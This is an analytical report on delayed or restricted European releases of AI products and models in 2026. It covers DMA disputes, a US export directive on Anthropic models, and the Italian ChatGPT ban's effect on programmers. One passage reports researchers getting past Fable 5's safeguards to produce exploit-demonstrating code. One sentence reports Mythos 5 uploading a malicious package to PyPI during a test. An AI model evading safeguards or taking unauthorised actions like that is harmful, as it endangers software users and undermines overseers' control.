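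How much income a company loses by delaying an EU launch depends heavily on what customers do in the meantime. A three-month delay costs the company almost nothing if existing subscribers keep paying while they use an older model, but far more than three months of sales if customers sign a two-year contract with a rival.

### Why products meet more rules than models

A company that sells only API access in the EU has to meet the AI Act's duties for the model, while its business customers make most of the decisions about their own users' data. More laws apply to an agent, a product that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. If the agent reads someone's mail, it also processes messages from people who have no relationship with the company, and some of those messages will mention illnesses or religion. If it makes purchases, consumer and payment law apply, and someone has to bear the cost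 of mistakes such as booking the wrong flight. If a company designated as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) builds the agent into an operating system, it may have to give rival agents the same access.

These risks add up. Suppose each of four laws carries an independent 3% chance of the €600 million enforcement case. If a service falls under only one of them, the expected cost is €18 million and the company should launch it. An agent that falls under all four has about an 11.5% chance of at least one case, which is above the break-even point in the example. A company can therefore reasonably release a model in Europe on the first day and hold back an agent that runs on it, even if it considers each risk small.

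### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple has twice held back AI features from European iPhones, citing the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). The first case was Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools that reached American users in late October 2024 and European iPhones in April 2025 (Aymeric, 2026, *Siri AI : votre iPhone en sera privé jusqu'au printemps 2027*).

The second case is Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. When Apple introduced it on 8 June 2026, it said EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argued that the Commission's reading of the DMA would require it to let any rival assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act in other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It warned that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple had proposed giving rivals safer access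 to the same features through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, which it wanted to introduce over 18 months while Siri AI was already available, but the Commission refused.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products, and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent could have competed for iPhone users on equal terms (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Regnier also said Apple had failed to develop ways of opening its system that met EU privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

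The two accounts are mostly compatible. Under the DMA, Apple could launch only if it gave rivals equal access, which it did not want to do on the first day. The security problem is real, since an assistant that can act in every app is dangerous if someone malicious controls it. But Apple's plan would also have given Siri AI a lead of up to 18 months in a market where the best model changes every few weeks. If Apple had launched without opening its system, the Commission could have fined it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, a much higher limit than under the GDPR or the AI Act.

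Siri AI did launch in the EU on Macs and on Apple's Vision Pro headset. The Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's. The GDPR and the AI Act cover all of these devices, so neither law can easily explain why Europeans have Siri AI on a laptop but not on a phone. The DMA would explain the difference well. Apple held the product back where the DMA applied, but that doesn't show that the law left it no choice.

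The delay also affects app developers. Apple told developers in the EU that they could not test or use the new Siri AI features for their iPhone apps. A Berlin company whose customers are mostly American would struggle to build for an assistant those customers already have.

Relations have since improved. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, spoke by video on 30 June (Stanciuc, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, 2026). On 8 December Cook's successor, John Ternus, said that Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone in a way that protected privacy and security, but he gave no date (trend, *KI-Siri*, 2026). European iPhones will get Siri AI in spring 2027 if Apple repeats the five-month gap of Apple Intelligence, which Aymeric calls the most favourable assumption.

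### Gemini Spark and Muse

Google, by contrast, gave no reason for leaving the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria out of its July 2026 expansion of Gemini Spark, according to *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026). The expansion covered more than 160 countries. With the user's permission, the agent uses the Chrome browser, saved passwords and logged-in accounts to arrange viewings or start a flight booking. A person has to approve any payment.

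The timing suggests that the DMA was the reason, because Google faced a deadline a few weeks later to let rival assistants on Android match its own assistant. But the DMA does not apply in Switzerland or the UK. All the excluded European countries have data protection laws similar to the GDPR, and an agent that uses saved passwords would raise difficult questions under any of them. Data protection therefore fits the European exclusions better, although the UK has its own rules for large platforms. Nigeria may have been left out for an unrelated reason.

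Google probably loses little by waiting to launch its Spark agent in the EU. Europeans can buy the same AI subscriptions at the same prices, and they get the new voice tools, image editor and spreadsheet features, but not Spark. Google loses income only from people who would have subscribed, or moved to a more expensive plan, because of the agent.

Meta launched its Muse agent in the EU three months after launching it in the US. Adults can use it in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. It is free for most tasks, as Faisal reported, so Meta too probably lost little direct income from the delay. It may have lost some potential users, since people who get used to a rival's agent and connect their accounts to it have less reason to switch.

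Users choose which connected accounts Muse may read, decide separately whether Meta can use their conversations to improve its models, and approve actions such as sending an email or buying something (GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026)). These controls address some of the objections European regulators raised to earlier products. It is unclear whether Meta needed the three months to build them.

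British users also waited about eleven weeks, even though neither the AI Act nor the DMA applies in Britain. EU-only rules may explain why EU users waited two weeks longer, but most of the delay more likely had a cause common to both markets, such as data protection law or Meta's decision to launch in the US first.

### Causes other than regulation

GovAI found a main cause other than regulation in only nine of its 68 cases. However, its count covers models, and commercial and technical problems may matter more for products.

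A company short of computing power loses less income by delaying a European launch. If American customers already use every chip it has, opening the service in Europe brings in no extra income until more chips arrive. But companies often ration by type of customer instead of by region. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 for a small group of business and security partners. Most paying ChatGPT subscribers could not use it that day, wherever they lived, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout, according to *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside. Such rationing delays access for Americans and Europeans alike, so a count of late European releases would not include it.

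The EU has 24 official languages, and a company has to test an assistant's answers and safeguards in each one it supports. This is a good reason to launch later in Finland than in Ireland, but not to keep an English version out of the whole EU. Language support also doesn't fully explain where Siri AI is available. In early November its test version still lacked many languages, apparently including German, according to mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026). But French iPhone owners still couldn't use it, even though it already answered in French on European Macs.

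Agents also depend on local businesses. A booking assistant is of little use in Portugal if it works only with American travel sites. Meta launched Muse in the EU before its local shopping and travel partners were ready, which suggests that a company can add them after launch.

### Missing European data processing

Customers that must keep their data in Europe, such as some banks and public bodies, cannot use a model until it has a European data zone. Their contracts, supervisors or internal policies may require European processing. The GDPR generally does not, because it allows transfers to the United States under certain conditions.

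GPT-6 Astra launched without such a zone, and OpenAI had not announced a date for one. European firms without strict data rules could still use the global version, so The AI Downside's claim that Europe did not get the model at all is an exaggeration.

A company has an ordinary commercial reason to add a European zone later. In a global zone, it can send a request to any available chip, so chips that serve Paris in the afternoon can serve Los Angeles when it is night in Paris. A European zone needs enough chips for Europe's busiest hour, and many of them will sit idle at night. Microsoft's 10% surcharge for the American zone is consistent with this extra cost. The company gains only the customers who would refuse the global version, so a European zone makes sense once there are enough such customers and chips are less scarce.

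Data residency therefore affects launch timing for partly regulatory and partly commercial reasons, because European rules and caution create the demand for it and the company decides how soon to meet that demand.

### Whether companies use regulation as an excuse

Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reported that Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who specialises in Apple, saw the company's delay mainly as a way to put pressure on the Commission. In Aymeric's account of the same reporting, Apple was counting on annoyed customers to turn public opinion against the regulator, but the strategy was slow to work.

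Apple's conduct gives this view some support. Apple blamed the EU in an unusually sharp press release as soon as it announced the product. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found this approach more remarkable than the delay itself. mobiFlip argues that Apple could have offered Siri AI without some of its features, as Google does with Gemini, and suspects that the assistant was not finished anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Europeans could already use the Mac version, although the iPhone version may have needed more work.

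A lobbying motive could change the decision in the worked example. At a 5% chance of enforcement, launching early was €20 million better than waiting. But if keeping the product out raised the chance of a rule change worth €500 million by five percentage points, that would add an average of €25 million to the value of waiting, and the company would wait. Apple could therefore have faced a real legal problem and also seen some value in making it public.

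Lobbying is a poor explanation for other cases. A company that withholds a product to turn customers against a law has to tell them which law is to blame, but Google named none when it left Europe out of Gemini Spark. Apple also left China out of the Siri AI launch (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*), so the EU was not the only market it left out.

The Siri AI case suggests that regulation influences launches, but that companies understate how much choice they had. Apple described a refusal by the Commission, but it could choose between sharing access and waiting. Outsiders can check such claims without knowing anyone's motives. If an EU rule is the reason for a delay, the product should be missing where the rule applies and available where it doesn't, and it should launch soon after the rule changes. Siri AI passes the first test because it is available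 on Macs in the EU, where the rule doesn't apply. The second can't be checked until Apple and the Commission reach an agreement.

### Whether companies would leave the EU

A company can also threaten to leave the EU. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later, he said that the company had no plans to leave.

Leaving is much harder to justify than waiting. In the worked example, the company would give up €240 million a year instead of €60 million once. If complying cost €10 million a year, leaving would save money only if the yearly chance of the €600 million enforcement case was above about 38%. A company that left would also lose some customers outside the EU. For example, a multinational based in Chicago that wants one AI tool for all its offices may not choose one that its Munich staff cannot use.

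The theory of the "Brussels effect", developed by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, predicts that companies will stay in the EU market and follow its rules worldwide. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two ways the rules spread. Companies adopt the EU's standard everywhere because a product that meets it can usually be sold anywhere, and other governments copy the EU's laws. Companies adopt the standard everywhere only if they can't easily take their business elsewhere and would find it difficult or expensive to make a separate version for Europe. Bradford's best-known digital example is the GDPR, whose standards Apple and Google adopted across their global markets.

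The second condition holds better for models than for products. Training a frontier model is too expensive to do twice, so if a laboratory respects copyright opt-outs or adds safeguards for the AI Act, American users get the resulting model too. Products are much easier to vary by region. Apple, Google and Meta all used ordinary regional controls to keep their assistants or agents out of the EU while selling them elsewhere. EU law therefore probably influences how companies build models worldwide, but has less effect on the features they add.

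Some early evidence suggests that the AI Act matters outside Europe. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their public disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But mentioning the Act does not show that a company applies it worldwide, and very few of the companies can be developers of frontier models. The article acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by changing only their European services.

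Critics doubt the theory. According to Crum, Engler argues that companies will differ widely in how easily they can separate their European business or get around the Act, and Pagallo argues that the Act is ambiguous and that technology may overtake it. Gikay expects over-regulation to drive innovation away from Europe. Crum himself thinks the Act is too open-ended to serve as a finished global standard. He expects governments to learn from one another's rules and copy selectively, with the EU as one participant among several. He also notes that the US government now openly opposes the enforcement of EU digital laws against American firms. This gives those firms another way to resist, and they don't lose sales by using it.

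Gikay's prediction has not come true for the largest laboratories, at least as far as sales are concerned. Meta refused the Code of Practice and has been among the EU's harshest critics, but it still brought Muse to Europe within three months. A company that has few European customers or gives its model away might decide differently, because it would have little income to lose. Meta's licence for multimodal Llama, which excluded Europeans, is perhaps the nearest any large laboratory has come to leaving. Llama was free to download, so Meta gave up little direct income.

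## American restrictions on European access

In June 2026 a US government order cut Europeans off from two models that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Claude Fable 5, the version on general sale, was available again within three weeks. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, first reached an EU institution in September.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. The model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and anyone who can find such flaws can also use them in attacks. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations through a trusted access programme called Project Glasswing. This gave them time to repair important software before models of similar ability became widely available, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities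 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model early, but CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reports that nobody else in Europe had early access. Europeans still benefited when a programme member fixed software that Europeans also used, such as a web browser. But a German bank outside the programme could not use the model to search its own code.

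In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company had also begun contacting member states. At the hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said the lack of Mythos was not urgent because companies were already patching their software successfully with less sophisticated models.

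In early June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*, which cites the Financial Times, lists seven EU members among the countries: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Anthropic also offered access to ENISA. The company was opening the programme to Europeans when the US government intervened.

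### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners the same day. On the evening of 12 June, it received a directive from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including company employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

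The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that, according to the New York Times, some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that had caused the alarm as misleading.

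Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, with which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The licence requirement applied to every foreign person in the world,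 including European companies, and the law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

### Why the models went off for everyone

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Location checks would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the API adds a further difficulty, because a business customer's software may pass on requests from employees of many nationalities without anyone logging in to Anthropic's service directly.

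Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, attributes the nationality rule to the limits of American law. Export controls give the government no obvious power to stop an American from using an American model at home. The alternatives were weaker because emergency sanctions powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad and exempt informational materials, while the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to recalling a product. According to the reporting he cites, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone.

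*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The licence requirement named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which may explain why the preview remained available.

### Whether access to a model is an export

A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not an export. Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it, but BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. In three earlier opinions, BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering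 a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay responds that engineers can similarly sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners do not cover that version.

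Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the challenge.

It is unclear whether export controls cover access through Anthropic's servers, but handing over the weights is much more likely to count as releasing technology. Hosting an American model in Europe would therefore not protect customers from export controls, and a European company with its own copy of the weights might be easier to regulate than one that used the API.

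### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Europeans who worked for these organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, but the exemption did not extend to European companies.

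Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, ending a 19-day absence, so Europeans got it back at the same time as Americans. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations, even though exporting it no longer required a licence. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign partners. European partners' access now depended on an informal arrangement, which is harder to challenge than an order because there is no published decision to take to court.

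### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day of the partial Mythos exemption. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at about 20 companies and reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI's announcement mentioned no country limit, but an AFP report published by Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), described the release as US-only.

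The public release followed on 9 July, after the government approved it, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. There is no sign of a separate European release date, so Europeans probably waited 13 days, like almost all Americans. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them".

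### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA's talks with Anthropic began in late May. The offer was public in early June, but a source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides still had to agree on a framework for secure access. ENISA was probably still negotiating and did not yet have access when the June directive was issued, although Constantin described it as cut off by the directive.

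On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The formal export controls had applied for only 18 days of the roughly 14 weeks since the offer. Negotiations over terms and Anthropic's continuing coordination with Washington could each explain much of the remaining time, but the public record does not show how much either contributed.

ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who said that the UK's AI Security Institute had not received it either. If so, the restriction was not specific to the EU.

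OpenAI was much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's speed, because much of the negotiating was probably done before Astra existed. OpenAI had been talking to the EU since May and had already given ENISA earlier models.

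| Model | First release | European access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, April | UK institute early; EU organisations from June |
| Fable 5 | Public, 9 June | Off from 12 June to 1 July, as in the US |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, 9 June | ENISA confirmed on 10 September |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies, 26 June | Probably 9 July, with the public release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected partners, 3 September | ENISA within about a week |

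### Whether Washington was targeting Europe

Many European politicians saw the June shutdown as proof that Washington could use AI to pressure them. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a "kill switch". Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said security measures should not discriminate against partners.

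Christakis considers the shutdown a contested safety measure, not a deliberate attack on Europe, because it also affected Americans and officials had reportedly wanted the models withdrawn for everyone. He thinks it was carried out with the wrong instrument. The order barred a French specialist defending a hospital but did not apply to an American criminal. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied cyber experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

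Others could see the restrictions as ordinary caution with a dangerous tool. Anthropic had itself kept Mythos from the public, and it supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* reported that US officials feared military intelligence users in China or Russia would misuse such models. In September Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a misconfigured test.

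Caution explains the limits on Mythos better than it explains the recall of Fable 5, because much weaker models could reproduce what had alarmed the government about Fable 5. Christakis's explanation best fits the evidence on that recall. But his point that Americans lost access too stopped applying to Mythos 5 on 26 June, when American organisations regained access and European ones did not. The government may have favoured American organisations because it can vet domestic companies more easily than foreign ones, rather than out of hostility. Even so, the decision left European defenders waiting and showed that Washington could use access as leverage if it chose to.

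### What EU law can do when American law forbids supply

EU law offers little help to a European customer denied access by American restrictions. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model so that its own evaluators can test it, or have a model restricted or withdrawn, but it does not oblige a company to sell one to customers such as banks or hospitals.

If an American order prohibited even that access, a company could be unable to obey both Washington and the Commission. The Commission could threaten to fine it, but the company would still lack an export licence. The practical solution would be to ask Washington for an exemption like the one it granted to approved American organisations in June.

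ENISA's access does not show that the AI Act can overcome such a conflict. ENISA gained access five weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, but the Commission attributed this to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Next Web presented the access as an early example of the Act at work, although the Act gives the power to test models to the AI Office, not ENISA.

The EU also has trade laws against foreign pressure. Its blocking statute protects European companies from certain foreign sanctions, but lawmakers wrote it to counter measures such as those against Cuba and Iran. Its anti-coercion instrument allows countermeasures when another country uses trade or investment restrictions to force a policy change. That instrument would fit the June directive poorly, because no American demand for such a change is publicly known.

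### American testing and Mythos access by December

American arrangements for testing models before release are largely voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework for companies to work with the government. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before a broad release. A White House accord of 29 September added voluntary commitments.

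Voluntary testing can still delay a launch, as it did with GPT-5.6. A delay to the whole public release affects Europeans and Americans equally, but Europeans fall behind when the US government lets a group of American companies start early. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that companies would at least know in advance which models might face controls.

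Access to Mythos has become less exclusive. Since version 5.1, verified security organisations have been able to apply for access through a programme with three levels, described in Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*. Version 5.2 was released on 9 November, also by application, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic offers its services in the EU, so European security firms can probably apply, but it is unclear whether they face the same conditions as American firms.

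On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access to Mythos 5.2 for verified US government security teams through Amazon's cloud for US public customers. It is unconfirmed whether ENISA has received this version. If it is still using Mythos 5, it is two versions behind.

### Europe's plans for its own models

The Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the directive, so the shutdown did not prompt the package, though it strengthened the case for it. The package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan reported that the Commission estimated total investment at €422 billion over a decade, including chips, cloud services and open-source software, but had not confirmed how to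 finance it.

Critics doubted the package would do much to reduce dependence. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement. Cristina Caffarra, who leads an industry group that campaigns for European technology, called it "very feeble". Even with more data centres, Europe would still depend on American chips, which are themselves subject to export controls.

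France's Mistral is the EU's most credible developer of large models, but in June its models trailed the American ones and it was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and the UK. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, favoured smaller and more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race.

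The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, considers full technological sovereignty unachievable. It expects Europe to move national security data to its own systems first, while businesses keep using American technology. It notes that Europe has some bargaining power, because American AI depends on allies for parts of the chip supply chain, including Dutch lithography machines. It proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they lead to another shutdown.

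The Commission is also trying to make access to foreign models more predictable. It is drawing up a blueprint with ENISA for structured access to advanced models, and a secure testing platform developed with its Joint Research Centre is due by the end of 2026. The platform could shorten the next negotiation by settling in advance how an EU body will keep a dangerous model secure, but its use would still depend on the developer and, for an American model, on the US government.

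## Whether withholding a model changes what Europeans use

When a company keeps a model out of the EU, some Europeans find a way to use it anyway and others turn to a rival. The effect of withholding the model is the difference between how much Europeans would use it if it were released and how much they use it now. The same comparison can be made for all frontier models together, to see whether Europeans go without the technology, whereas use of the withheld model shows only how well the restriction works.

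### Working out the effect

Suppose that D people in the EU would use a model if its developer released it there. A share l of them use it despite the restriction, for example through a VPN. This is leakage. Of the others, a share s use another frontier model instead, which is substitution. Withholding the model then has two effects:

- D(1 − l) fewer people use the withheld model;
- D(1 − l)(1 − s) fewer people use any frontier model.

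With invented figures of D = 1,000, l = 0.2 and s = 0.75, 200 people use the model anyway and 800 do without it. Of those 800, 600 use a rival and the other 200 have no frontier model. If the restriction lasts 71 days, as it did for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's app, those without a frontier model lose about 39 user-years of access (200 × 71 ÷ 365). Ignoring leakage and substitution would put the loss at 195 user-years.

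The formula includes the number of people but not the quality of the models they use. The 600 who use a rival model still lose whatever the withheld model does better, which might matter a lot to a specialist but little to someone drafting emails.

Nobody can observe D directly, because it describes a release that did not happen. Researchers instead look for a place that lost access to a model while similar places kept it.

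### Italy's ban as an experiment

Italy's data protection order of 2023 led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy from 31 March to 28 April, while people in neighbouring countries could still use it. The decision surprised almost everyone, so users had no time to prepare.

The main studies use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much an activity changed in Italy after the ban, then subtract the change in similar countries over the same weeks. The remainder is the estimated effect of the ban, assuming Italy would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other countries.

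The ban differs from a typical non-release in two ways. It took away a tool that people had already built into their work, so some of the disruption came from having to change habits. It also covered only one product, so GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built with OpenAI, kept working in Italy throughout.

### Programmers' output

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records public activity with the time and the user's name. Economists used these records to see whether Italian programmers got less done without ChatGPT.

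*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which appeared while the ban was still in force, compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

The 50% fall refers only to the chance that a user published a new software release on a given day, which was 2.4% to begin with. The fall appeared only among the roughly 4,600 users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Releases are so rare that the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

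Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. It covered four working days before the ban and four after it. On an average day, 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub. The estimated effect of the ban was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from about −1 to +2 percentage points, which rules out a general halving of activity.

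Users did, however, become less likely to close issues (mark a reported bug or task as resolved). The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

Less experienced users, defined as those with accounts created in 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code contained errors that these users struggled to spot, though they acknowledge that the tool may simply have distracted them.

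Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They compared users in Italy with users in the other two countries who had similar profiles and activity. They measured productivity by adding up new projects, code changes and proposals to change other people's code.

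By this measure, productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 10%. Italian users averaged about six of these actions a week, so a typical user did one or two fewer over the four weeks. Productivity fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

The study also found that users took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although the statistical evidence is weak. Reviews and discussions of other people's work didn't change significantly during the ban, but rose to 9.6% above their earlier level once it ended. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's return freed time for helping others. But if ChatGPT had also been freeing time for this before the ban, it is odd that the activity didn't fall when ChatGPT disappeared.

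### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to time. They argue that four days are too few to show the effect because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing.

Their own weekly estimates cast doubt on this explanation. If the ban's effect had built up slowly, the fall should have been smallest in the first week. Instead, the largest fall, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined. The estimates for the second and third weeks are smaller and not statistically significant, and the fall in the fourth week is only weakly significant.

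The choice of measure could matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main test records only whether someone did any work that day. A programmer who makes four changes instead of five therefore shows no change in their data, but a 20% fall in Bonabi and colleagues' data. The measure can't fully explain the difference either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions. The other possible explanations are the comparison countries, the matching of users and the sample.

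Beginners showed a gain in one study and a loss in the other, which may be partly because the groups differ. Someone who had been on GitHub for six years could count as less experienced in the 2024 paper but not as a novice in the later study.

A rough calculation can test whether 6.4% is plausible. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment at two companies, in which programmers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. A programmer who lost that gain would complete about 21% fewer tasks. For the average across all Italian users to fall by 6.4%, about three in ten would have had to lose that much help. If half of ChatGPT's users bypassed the block, about six in ten Italian users would have had to rely on ChatGPT beforehand, which seems high for a chatbot that was four months old.

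The 6.4% estimate is therefore more believable if leakage was low, and otherwise may be somewhat too high. The ban probably reduced Italian programmers' output by a few per cent at most, and the evidence for any overall loss comes from only one of the two large studies.

### What Italians could use instead

If Italians had moved to another chatbot, a small loss of output would show that rivals were good replacements. If they had no rival to move to, the same small loss would suggest that programmers could manage without a chatbot, or that many still reached ChatGPT.

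Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) state that Claude and Bard were still accessible in Italy during the ban. This is wrong for Bard, which launched in the EU on 13 July, eleven weeks after the ban ended (Meyer, 2023, *Google brings Bard A.I. to Europe and Brazil*). Claude's own app did not officially reach the EU until May 2024. Italians could have used Bard only by getting around Google's regional restriction, so anyone willing to do that could have kept using ChatGPT.

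Bonabi and colleagues give the correct dates, but these do not establish their claim that developers could not have switched to another general-purpose model. A model can be available in a country through another company's product before its developer launches there. On 3 April, Antonio (2023), a contributor to a mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic University of Turin, suggested using Poe instead of a VPN. Poe, run by the question-and-answer site Quora, offered ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. His post shows that some people knew of other routes, though it does not prove that Poe worked from Italy. Using ChatGPT through Poe from Italy would count as leakage, while using Claude would count as substitution.

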